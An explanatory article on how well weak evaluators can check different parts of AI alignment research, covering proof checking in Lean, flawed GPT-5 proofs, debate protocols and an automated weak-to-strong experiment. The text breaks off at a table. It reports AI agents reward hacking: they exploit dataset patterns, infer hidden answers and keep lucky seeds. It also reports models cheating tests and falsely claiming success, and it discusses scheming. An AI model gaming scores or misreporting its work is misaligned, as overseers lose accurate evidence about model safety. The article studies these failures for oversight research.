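# Which parts of alignment research are easy or hard to supervise, and why weak evaluators miss errors in the hard parts

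## What alignment research consists of and what checking it means

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as intended and finding out whether they do. Most of the work today is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Alignment researchers work at the companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at universities, non-profits and a few government bodies. Over the past few years, the models themselves have started doing part of the research by writing the code for experiments, running them and reading through the results. An evaluator then has to judge whether the work is right. The evaluator can be a person, another AI model, a program or a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule), and how many errors it catches depends heavily on the kind of work it is checking.

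### Why laboratories want AI to do the work

One reason is a shortage of people. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about six times as many did by 2025. That is still a small fraction of AI research. If AI speeds up the development of more capable models but not safety work, safety work will fall behind.

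Another reason concerns supervision. Developers train today's models partly by having people rate their answers and pushing the models towards the answers that people rate highly. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led a team at OpenAI, argued that this would stop working once models became much smarter than the people rating them. They wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher and have it work on the problem, rather than solve it directly themselves. In an interview that year, AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike described the aim as handing over as many of the team's own tasks as possible.

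Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, where much of the handover has happened. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that Claude writes almost all of the team's research code, runs standard procedures mostly by itself and does most of the reading of transcripts (records of what a model said and did during a test). The team needs a model that is as good as its members at this research and that they can trust to do it, a goal he thinks is modest compared with aligning a superintelligence.

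*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the plan as a chain. Researchers start with an AI agent they have good reason to trust. With its help, they gather evidence about its more capable successor and combine it into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the successor is to be dangerously misaligned. If the estimate is low enough, they deploy the successor, which then helps assess the next model. People do less of the work at each step. A mistaken assessment early in the chain therefore means that an untrustworthy agent works on every later assessment.

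### The subtasks

"Alignment research" covers jobs that have little in common apart from their purpose. Seven of them matter here:

- Proving theorems. Example: showing that, under stated assumptions, a judge with limited time can still reach the right verdict when two AI systems argue opposite sides.
- Writing experiment code. Example: a script that trains a model on a new dataset and then counts how often it lies.
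- Developing training methods. Example: a procedure that makes a model more accurate than the error-ridden labels it learns from.
- Writing research papers. Example: a complete study, from the question through the experiments to the claims.
- Designing tests. Example: a simulated situation in which a model faces imminent shutdown unless it harms someone.
- Interpreting results. Example: deciding whether a model that behaved well in that simulation is well-behaved, or had noticed that it was in a test.
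- Making the overall safety assessment. Example: weighing several hundred such results and arriving at one probability.

Choosing which projects to pursue is a separate task, and Bowkis and colleagues count it among those that are hard to check. Leike grants that models may lag in this kind of research taste, but says such decisions take up only a very small part of his team's time.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

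In 2024, Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, and much of the later discussion uses this distinction. As Bowkis and colleagues restate it, a crisp task has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task, such as saying what a research paper implies, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Crisp and fuzzy are the ends of a spectrum, and most work falls between them.

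Alignment research has an unusually large share of fuzzy tasks. A team trying to make a model better at mathematics can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. The score is close to what the team wants. An alignment team wants to know whether the model will do something harmful once deployed, and it cannot responsibly find out by letting the model try. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, suggests that this lack of safe feedback from outcomes is part of what makes a task fuzzy. Leike (2024), in the conference talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of judging whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. The question has a true answer, but running the actions to find it could injure people.

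So researchers use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the property they care about, such as a score on an honesty test or a reading of the model's internal activity. Even when a proxy can be measured precisely, how well it predicts the model's behaviour elsewhere remains a fuzzy question.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides the field in a similar way. He is most hopeful about automating research that people can evaluate through experiment, formal methods or both. He wants to use a lot of that research to help with the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research.

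The division between crisp and fuzzy tasks is less clean in practice, because crisp tasks contain fuzzy decisions. Code can pass every test and the project's maintainers might still refuse to adopt it, which is why the LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* suggests asking them. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the AI Security Institute paper, pressed this point with Leike in a comment that also appears on the page of *Scalable oversight at Resolution*. A model that writes a new codebase makes dozens of small judgement calls, such as what to plot or which pattern is interesting enough to flag, and Pfau worries that people can't double-check them all. Leike replied that most of these calls arguably don't matter much, though he agreed that getting models to perform better on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's biggest weak points. Neither said how many such calls change a study's conclusion.

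### Fuzzy tasks that people judge well, and fuzzy tasks that they judge badly

Fuzzy tasks, meaning those without exact criteria for a correct answer, can still be easy to check. For example, almost nobody could define "bus" exactly, but people can easily and correctly say whether a picture contains one. Bowkis and colleagues put much ordinary writing in the same class, because readers can tell good prose from bad reliably enough to train a model on their judgments.

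The four authors call other fuzzy tasks hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the output errs consistently in a particular direction. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. The evidence for it was poor and the belief was nearly universal, so consulting more physicists would not have corrected the error. It took the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to overturn the belief.

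How hard a task is to supervise also depends on who is supervising. A layperson may be systematically wrong about a question that a specialist finds easy. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments in which researchers give non-specialists such questions, along with some form of help, and score their verdicts against the specialists'.

The table places the seven subtasks on both scales. Bowkis and colleagues put proofs and code at the crisp end, and they count judging a proxy's relevance and combining evidence among the hard-to-supervise tasks. The other placements are inferences from their definitions.

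| Subtask | Crisp or fuzzy? | How well can people judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Crisp | Well, as to whether the proof holds; whether the theorem matters is a separate and fuzzier question |
| Experiment code | Mostly crisp | Well, as to whether it runs and passes tests; less well for the small choices inside it |
| Training methods | Crisp where the true answers exist to score against | Well for the score; less well for what the score stands for |
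| Research papers | Mixed | Unevenly: the calculations are easier to check than the claims about what they imply |
| Test design | Fuzzy | Badly, since nobody can directly observe the property that the test is meant to reveal |
| Interpretation of results | Fuzzy | Badly, for the same reason |
| Overall safety assessment | Fuzzy | Badly, and the evidence to be combined is also correlated |

Optimists and pessimists disagree about the row on training methods. Leike argues that several areas of alignment research are already measurable. For example, work on training strong models from weak labels has a standard score called performance gap recovered. It measures how much of the gap between a weak supervisor and a fully supervised strong model a method closes. For other areas, he suggests that researchers could write a marking scheme and keep refining it until it is hard to cheat. If he is right,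 much of the fuzzy work can move up the table. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that someone still has to decide whether the score tracks alignment, and that this judgement, the hardest one, is no easier than before. Leike can be right that a piece of research is measurable even if they are right that it still requires this judgement.

### Noise and systematic error

The word "systematic" does a lot of work in the definition above, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a reviewer who reads research claims judges 70% of them correctly. Now let five such reviewers vote, and suppose that their mistakes are independent, so that one reviewer's slip makes another's no more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are:

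- all five right: 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360
- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309

The sum is about 0.84, so five mediocre reviewers together are about as reliable as one fairly good reviewer. Twenty-five would be right about 98% of the time. Errors of this sort are noise, which a laboratory can reduce by paying for more reviews.

Suppose instead that all five reviewers learned the subject from the same textbook, and all five miss one kind of flaw, which appears in 30% of the claims. Each is still right 70% of the time. But they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is also right 70% of the time, and adding a hundred reviewers with the same training would not change that. The vote is also unanimous every time, which looks like very strong confirmation to an outsider.

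A majority vote can even be less reliable than a single reviewer. If five reviewers judge independently and each has a 30% chance of catching a particular kind of error, a majority of them will catch it only about 16% of the time.

A reviewer's average accuracy is 70% in both the independent panel and the panel with the shared textbook, so it does not distinguish them. Telling the panels apart requires some claims already known to be true or false, and these are scarce in the hard-to-supervise parts of alignment research.

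An evaluator can also make two kinds of mistakes. A false acceptance is approving work that is wrong, and a false rejection is turning down work that is right. Suppose an evaluator reviews 100 research claims, 80 sound and 20 flawed, and rejects 8 of the sound claims and accepts 10 of the flawed ones. The evaluator has judged 82 of the 100 claims correctly but has accepted half of the flawed ones. The accepted claims are 72 sound ones and 10 flawed ones, so about one in eight is flawed.

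Accepting a flawed result can also do more harm than rejecting a sound one. A false rejection wastes effort and may lead researchers to abandon a useful method, but a false acceptance becomes part of the evidence for a safety assessment. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such an error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on this, because deploying a misaligned model may be what exposes the error.

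### Two kinds of help for a weak evaluator

A weak evaluator is one that is less capable at a task than the system whose work it judges. Researchers have pursued two main approaches to getting good results despite this.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a weak evaluator judge work it could not judge unaided. Leike describes their common theme as the idea that evaluating work should be easier than producing it. For example, a person may fail to find a bug in a long program but confirm it quickly once an AI assistant points to the line. Someone still has to check the assistant's remark, but it is shorter and simpler than the program, and another assistant can help check it. Other methods have two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, or break a large question into small ones that a person can answer.

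Weak-to-strong supervision relies on the model being trained rather than on a stronger evaluator. The developer trains a strong model on labels or feedback from a weaker evaluator, hoping that the model learns the intention behind the labels without copying their mistakes. Experiments imitate this future situation by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. Researchers train the small model on half of a dataset with correct answers, have it label the other half, and train a larger model on those labels. They then compare the larger model with the small one and with a copy of the larger model trained on correct answers. Leike himself calls this reasoning by analogy, since people differ from small models and presumably make different mistakes.

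### Setting deliberate sabotage aside

An AI system doing alignment research might secretly work against it. Researchers call such a system a schemer, and Bowkis and colleagues define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. They assume the system is not scheming so they can ask what could still go wrong, and the cases below make the same assumption. This assumption matters because the chain of agents described earlier must start with a trustworthy agent, and nothing in the argument shows that it does.

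The remaining errors are ones that nobody intended and nobody notices. A laboratory that accepts a flawed result believes it has aligned its next model, whereas it would know it had failed if it had found no method at all. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a model trained on judges' mistaken verdicts will repeat the mistakes, and the same judges will approve them.

An AI system can be careless or less than candid without having a hidden plan. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), writes that in his experience AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. That is one experienced user's account, but developers' own tests have found similar behavior. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published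 in April 2026 for coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and anyone who knows that a task is impossible will know that a report of success is false. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch, but they expect that to change as laboratories give AI systems work whose results are harder to verify.

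## Mathematical proofs, checked by machine or by reading

An evaluator can check mathematical proofs more reliably than any other part of alignment research, as long as the proofs are written in a language a computer can process. Programs called proof assistants check these proofs, and OpenAI uses one named Lean for its mathematical results.

### How Lean checks a proof

For example, to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines a whole number n as even if n = 2k for some whole number k. The proof then has four steps.

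1. By assumption a is even, so a = 2k for some k.
2. By assumption b is even, so b = 2m for some m.
3. The author proposes k + m as the number that shows a + b to be even.
4. It remains to show that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which follows from the distributive law, a theorem already in Lean's library.

Lean keeps track of the established facts and the remaining goals, and accepts a step only if one of its fixed rules permits it. If the author had proposed k × m in step 3, the remaining goal would have been 2k + 2m = 2km. That is false for most numbers, so no rule would have completed the proof. Authors can leave a gap in a proof by typing "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning, so readers look for these gaps. When OpenAI published ten machine-generated results in August 2026, Quartz reported that the files contained no such gaps.

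A small program called the kernel makes Lean's final check of a proof. It only compares steps with rules, so it works equally well whether the proof came from a student or from a model that outperforms every mathematician. Here a very weak evaluator can reliably check the work of a very strong author. The kernel could have a bug, which is one reason programmers have written independent checkers; Lean's website lists a public benchmark for them. A proof that passes establishes that the conclusion follows from the axioms, the definitions and the assumptions in the statement.

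With a checker like this, failed attempts cost money, but nobody has to read them. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested language models on 492 formally stated conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. The models resolved 147 on a budget of $50 per conjecture, and the paper estimates that the best models would resolve about 216 at $200 each.

### Proofs that convince and are false

Mathematicians write most of their proofs in prose and formulas and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, so the evaluator is a person, who can miss errors. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) tested GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, on proofs of this kind. They wrote five conjectures in their own specialty, submodular maximization, which concerns choosing a set of items when each addition brings diminishing returns. They expected a strong student to prove each one within a day. For each conjecture,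 they gave GPT-5 a short description and one or two relevant papers, but not their own guess at the answer.

GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three of the five. Its other two proofs were wrong, but Feldman and Karbasi write that both looked plausible and even convincing until they examined them in detail.

One of the false proofs concerned an algorithm that builds a solution one item at a time under two constraints. The published proof for a single constraint compares the algorithm's choices with the best possible solution. Each time the algorithm adds an item, the proof deletes the one item in the best solution that conflicts with it. If the best solution has k items, k − i are left after i rounds. With two constraints, each new item can conflict with two others, so only k − 2i may be left. GPT-5 still used k − i. If the best solution has ten items, this gives six left after four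 rounds, when there may be only two. GPT-5 did not write out in full the step where this mattered, on the grounds that it was the same as in the published paper. The answer ended with "sanity checks" and a reasonable-looking guarantee of one ninth of the best value in the standard case.

The other false proof was meant to show that a quantity was at least a certain size. In such a proof, a number can be replaced with a smaller one but not a larger one. GPT-5 dropped a factor it had described as at most 1, which made the number larger.

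Even the nearly correct proofs contained slips. In the second problem, the algorithm may exceed its constraint by some factor in exchange for a value close to the best. Here p measures how irregular the constraint is, and ε is the share of the best value that the algorithm may lose. For p = 1 and ε = 1/2, one line of GPT-5's proof amounts to 0.5 ≤ 0.61 ≤ 0.5, which is false, so Lean would reject it. Feldman and Karbasi saw that the proof worked without the middle term. An expert reader can repair a good proof in this way, but a reader who is used to filling in small gaps may also assume that a gap can be filled when it can't.

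The two mathematicians' own conjecture for the same problem turned out to be wrong. For p = 3 and ε = 1/16, it put the factor at 2, while GPT-5's formula gives 10. They concluded that GPT-5 was right, since the factor ought to grow as the constraint becomes more irregular. If they had graded the answers against their conjecture without reading the proof, they would have marked a correct result as wrong.

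Five conjectures are too few to estimate an error rate, and GPT-5 is now an old model, but the problem remains with newer models. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and released 722 manuscripts by a much stronger model that it had not yet made public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed, and that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Readers therefore had only prose or an incomplete formal proof for more than 200 problems. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

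OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in the first manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts.

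Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but it includes only errors found by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Infobae, expects that most of the results are correct or fixable but that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Review is also slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty manuscripts close to his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

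More computing power may close much of this gap. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's statement that, for an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. If the ratio is similar for other results, a laboratory could require a Lean proof for nearly all of them. But these figures come from one company and cover one problem, and formalising takes longer in fields whose basic definitions are not yet in Lean's library.

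### Correct theorems about the wrong thing

Lean checks a proof against the statement the author typed in, which may not be the one people care about. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. An author who forgets this when translating a conjecture about differences can prove a different and much easier conjecture. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. A specialist can confirm this by reading each statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

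In alignment theory, someone also has to decide whether the theorem applies to real AI systems. One example is a guarantee for debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI, and related it to more general results of the same kind. In this example, a long computation passes through the states x₀, x₁, …, x_T, and a fixed rule f produces each state from the one before. The debaters agree on x₀ but disagree on the output, x_T, and the judge has time to check only one step.

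1. The judge asks both debaters for the state halfway along the disputed stretch.
2. If their answers differ, the first half becomes the disputed stretch. If their answers match, the second half does.
3. The judge repeats this until the debaters agree on one state and disagree on the very next.
4. The judge applies f to the agreed state and rules for the debater whose next state matches the result.

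Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a computation of a million steps (about 2²⁰) takes about 20 rounds. The theorem is that a debater who always reports the true states wins. Any state the two debaters agree on must be true, because the truthful debater reported it. Applying f to the last agreed state therefore gives the true next state, which is the one the truthful debater named.

Lean could certify this argument completely. The argument depends on the assumptions that the question is a computation with a fixed rule, that at least one debater reports true states, and that the judge applies the rule correctly. Lean cannot test whether these assumptions hold for a particular model and judge.

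The computation assumption holds for some questions about AI. A language model computes its next word from the numbers that make up the model, so two debaters could settle a dispute about that word in this way. The assumption doesn't hold for the question of whether the model would deceive its users, because nobody has written down a step-by-step rule for answering it from those numbers.

The theorem proves that the truthful side has a winning strategy, but not that training will find it. It therefore doesn't establish that debaters trained to win will be truthful. Researchers have to test whether a trained debater reports true states, and they can test only a sample of its behavior.

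The assumption about the judge is stricter than it looks. Suppose a judge misjudges only one step in a million. A dishonest debater who knows which step it is can report the true states up to it and false ones afterwards. The dispute then narrows to that step, and the dishonest debater wins.

An honest AI researcher could therefore produce hundreds of certified theorems about debaters and judges that are unlike any real ones. But Leike told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, in 2023 that he would be excited to see formal verification, or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, play a part in aligning superintelligence, though he did not know what would be feasible. A guarantee about training could replace the assumption that a debater is truthful, but someone would then have to check whether the real training run met its conditions.

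### Whether evaluating is easier than generating

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to researchers, Leike (2023) argued that in many fields, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. Scalable oversight is based on this principle.

Leike's main example is NP, the computer science term for the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, only requires looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, but finding the solution can take a long search, especially on larger grids. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. In Leike's everyday examples, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and customers can pick the phone they prefer without being able to build one.

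When a listener interrupted, Leike conceded that cryptography has exceptions. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than checking whether a signature is yours. Another listener pointed out that digital signatures are very hard to forge without the secret key, but anyone can verify them. Cryptographers designed them to be easy to verify, just as Lean's developers designed it to make proofs easy to check. Most research isn't designed to be easy to check. Later in the talk, Leike wondered whether anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good.

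A listener also brought up IP = PSPACE, a theorem from around 1990. It shows that a weak verifier can get reliable answers from a far more powerful, untrusted prover by asking randomly chosen follow-up questions. This works even for some questions about who wins a board game with too many lines of play for the verifier to examine. But the listener had looked for a non-mathematical counterpart and found none. The proof converts the question into a claim about polynomials, where one false answer forces the prover to give further and larger false answers. Nobody has a comparable conversion for arguments in ordinary language.

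Even for problems in NP, only a yes answer is guaranteed to have a proof that can be checked quickly. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but there may be no equally short proof that a puzzle has none. Similarly, a research reviewer can confirm a flaw that somebody points out, but finding no flaw does not establish that none exists. Leike acknowledged that an assistant may fail to find all the bugs in code. Unlike a prose proof, a complete Lean proof rules out errors in the reasoning.

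The Gödel Test partly supports Leike's claim that evaluating is easier than generating. Feldman and Karbasi found the mistakes in GPT-5's proof about two constraints without having a proof of their own, and they came to think the problem was harder than they had assumed. But checking took them longer than writing took GPT-5, which spent less than twelve minutes on each answer. The checking was so laborious that they limited themselves to five conjectures and one model.

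Leike argued that alignment researchers could hardly communicate if evaluating ideas were as hard as having them, because a good idea would spread only if everyone came up with it independently. This is a reasonable argument that researchers can recognise good work. But supervision also requires them to reject bad work, and people can have the first ability without the second. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, recognised the value of Maxwell's equations for light while they believed in the aether. Leike also warned that an AI system has an incentive to make alignment proposals that look good to people but have flaws they would struggle to find. He said a core difficulty is knowing which proposals people can evaluate.

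## An experiment with a hidden answer key: AI agents improve weak-to-strong training

Researchers have to test a new training method by training a model with it and measuring the result, because no proof assistant can certify that the method works. But if they already know the right answers to the test questions, a program can do the measuring, and an AI agent can try many ideas before a person reads any of them. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment of this kind at Anthropic. The researchers gave nine AI agents an open problem in alignment research, hid the answers and let the agents try to raise a score.

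The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model on a weaker model's imperfect labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had studied it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves.

### Performance gap recovered

The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the accuracy of three models on the same test questions: the weak supervisor, the student (the strong model trained with the supervisor's help) and a fully supervised student (a copy of the strong model trained on correct answers). The fully supervised student's accuracy is the ceiling.

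PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (fully supervised student − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the questions correctly and the ceiling is 80%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. A student that gets 64.6% right has recovered 4.6 of those 20 points, a PGR of 0.23. A student that gets 79.4% right has recovered 19.4 points, a PGR of 0.97. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

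A PGR of 0.97 does not mean that the student is right 97% of the time. In this example, even a student with a PGR of 1 would get a fifth of the questions wrong. Luck also affects the score more when the gap between the two models is small. Here one percentage point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05, but if the ceiling were 64%, it would change the PGR by 0.25. That is a good reason to use two models that are far apart in ability, as Wen and colleagues did.

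### The agents against two researchers

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about four billion. Both are free to download. They are also very small by current standards, so each training run took less than two hours.

Wen and colleagues built three datasets of questions with two possible answers:

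- Chat: which of two replies to a user is better?
- Mathematics: is this proposed solution correct?
- Code: is this program correct?

Each dataset had two hidden test sets. One resembled the training questions, and the other was out-of-distribution, meaning its questions came from a different source or were harder. The out-of-distribution mathematics test, for example, used problems from the AIME, an American school competition.

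Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat dataset. The simplest trained the student on the supervisor's unmodified labels, and another used only the labels the supervisor was confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The workspaces contained no correct answers to the training or test questions. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which compared them with the hidden answers and returned the PGR. The agents could do this as often as they liked.

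After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the nine agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97 on the chat dataset. The agents' work and the training runs cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

It is less clear how the agents' ability compares with the researchers'. *Takes on automating alignment*, a forum post, suggests that people could have outperformed the agents if they had run the same number of experiments, though nobody has tested this. The two researchers were also tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. These differences may not matter to a laboratory deciding how to spend $18,000, since the point of using agents is to run many experiments cheaply.

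The researchers also helped the agents by giving each one a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that their best PGR without directions was almost three times the human one but well short of 0.97. More detailed instructions made the agents do worse. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing stopped them from first running a small experiment to see whether an idea was worth pursuing.

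In *Import AI 454*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the study a very early sign that AI systems could automate AI research. He thinks proposing research directions was the only meaningful role people played. But the researchers also chose the problem, built the datasets and threw out results that agents had obtained by cheating, and the score would have meant much less without that work.

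### How two of the methods work

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One of the simplest, with a PGR of 0.68, changes only the order in which the student trains on the supervisor's labels. Suppose the supervisor labels 1,000 examples and gets 600 right, 350 of them among the 500 it is most confident about and 250 among the other 500. Its labels on the less confident half are no better than coin flips.

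1. The student trains only on the confident half, going through it twice. Here 70% of the labels are correct.
2. The same student then trains on all 1,000 examples, going through them three times at half the learning rate, so that each example changes it less.

The student learns the more reliable pattern first, and the noisier labels then disrupt it less. The agents called this method MDL Curriculum. It relies on the supervisor being right more often when it is confident. If the supervisor were confidently wrong about one kind of question, the student would learn that error first.

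Another method, EM Posterior, had a PGR of 0.78. It corrects the labels before the student trains on them. Before any training, the strong model compares the two replies under several differently worded prompts and in both orders. The method estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example, taking into account the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model agrees. It then combines the supervisor's and the strong model's judgments using Bayes' rule.

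For example, suppose the supervisor prefers reply A, and it is right 60% of the time on examples like this one. The strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. The combined probability that A is better is

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

The corrected label therefore favours B. After training on the corrected labels, the student replaces the original strong model in the calculation, and the method corrects the labels again.

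A specialist can follow both methods and see why they might work. Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. This supports Leike's claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it, although he co-wrote the study. Wen and colleagues don't expect verification to stay this easy. They expect methods that are hard to verify to appear eventually if laboratories reward agents only for the score, and they suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

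### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents also found ways to raise their PGR that had nothing to do with learning from a weak supervisor. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it took several forms:

- Exploiting accidental patterns in a dataset. Some of the models that wrote the programs in the code dataset made more mistakes than others, so an agent grouped programs by their likely author and used the group to guess whether a program was correct.
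- Finding the answer by another route. On the code dataset, agents wrote tests for the programs and ran them, which made both the supervisor and the student unnecessary.
- Keeping lucky results. An agent trained the same method many times with different random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run) and kept the best one.
- Inferring hidden answers from the scores that the server returned.

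The mathematics dataset shows how a shortcut can produce an excellent score. It contained several proposed solutions to each problem, and an agent noticed that the most common final answer was usually correct. Suppose six of the ten solutions to a problem end in 42, and the others end in 12, 40, 41 and 45. A simple rule marks the six as correct and the other four as incorrect. If the answer is 42, the rule judges all ten correctly. If the answer is 40, it wrongly accepts the six and wrongly rejects one, so it judges only three correctly.

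Now suppose that every problem looks like this, with the correct answer always among the ten, and that the most common answer is correct for 70% of problems. The rule's average accuracy is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 30% = 79%. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 80%, that is a PGR of 0.95, even though the rule uses neither the supervisor's labels nor any mathematics. The rule would also fail where people most need help, on problems so hard that most solvers make the same mistake, because the most common answer would be wrong.

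Someone who saw only the score could not tell this rule from a real advance in weak-to-strong supervision, though anyone who read the method would quickly spot the problem. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used such hacks, but they could disqualify only the ones they recognised.

None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, although they had worked hard to make the datasets resistant. They had balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that an agent could not guess that programs for hard problems were wrong. They had also collected programs from many different models, so that one model's style would not reveal which programs were correct, but an agent worked out which model had written which programs. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chat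 dataset, the hardest of the three to hack, for the main experiment.

Testing on unfamiliar data is the usual way to expose a shortcut, because an accidental pattern in one dataset often disappears in another. But on mathematics and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the out-of-distribution tests, probably because the researchers built these harder tests in much the same way as the training data. If a test set of competition problems also has several solutions per problem, the most common answer may well be a good guess there too.

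### Luck and unlimited attempts

Keeping the luckiest random seed can inflate a score considerably, even though it looks more innocent than the other hacks. Suppose a method's true accuracy is 70%, which is a PGR of 0.5 with the supervisor and ceiling used above, and its measured accuracy varies by chance between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest result from 100 seeds will typically be about two and a half standard deviations above the average, or roughly 73.8%. This raises the PGR from 0.5 to 0.69, though the method is no better. In the most extreme case Wen and colleagues saw, an agent used its luckiest model to train the next generation of models and then repeated the process.

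The researchers acknowledge that unlimited scoring made their test set more like a validation set, which is used to choose between methods and so makes the chosen one look better than it is. Some of the 0.97 may be this kind of luck, and the published figures don't show how much. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any looser limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and the same hacks came back.

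Other researchers have since seen the same behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, even though another model reviewed the agents' code.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three experiments at Arcadia Impact, a research group, each with four to six Claude agents. In one, the agents were teaching a model made-up concepts. The hidden score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge initially reported that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work. The team then copied the agents at various points in the run and asked the copies what they were doing. One agent had concluded that the hidden score was mostly noise and had submitted more than ten nearly identical entries in a row, hoping for a lucky result. Agents could lie in such interviews, but this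 one was open about what it had done.

According to the post, these lapses had not spoiled the run as a whole, and the greater worry was that the researcher had missed them. Researchers who already have an idea of how a run went are likely to ask their AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

Telling an agent what the score is for may not help either. One reader of the post had told Claude that the visible score was only a proxy and that its true goal was to do well on a separate test set it would never see. Claude's last 13 submissions still differed only in their random seeds. This is a single anecdote, but a careful researcher would think of adding the same instruction.

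### Whether the methods work elsewhere

Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' methods on datasets that the agents never worked on. They took two methods from the chat dataset and applied them to mathematics and code. They allowed themselves to adjust settings such as the learning rate, but not to add or remove any part of a method. The table gives the PGRs Anthropic reported.

| Method | Mathematics | Code |
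|---|---|---|
| The best method on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
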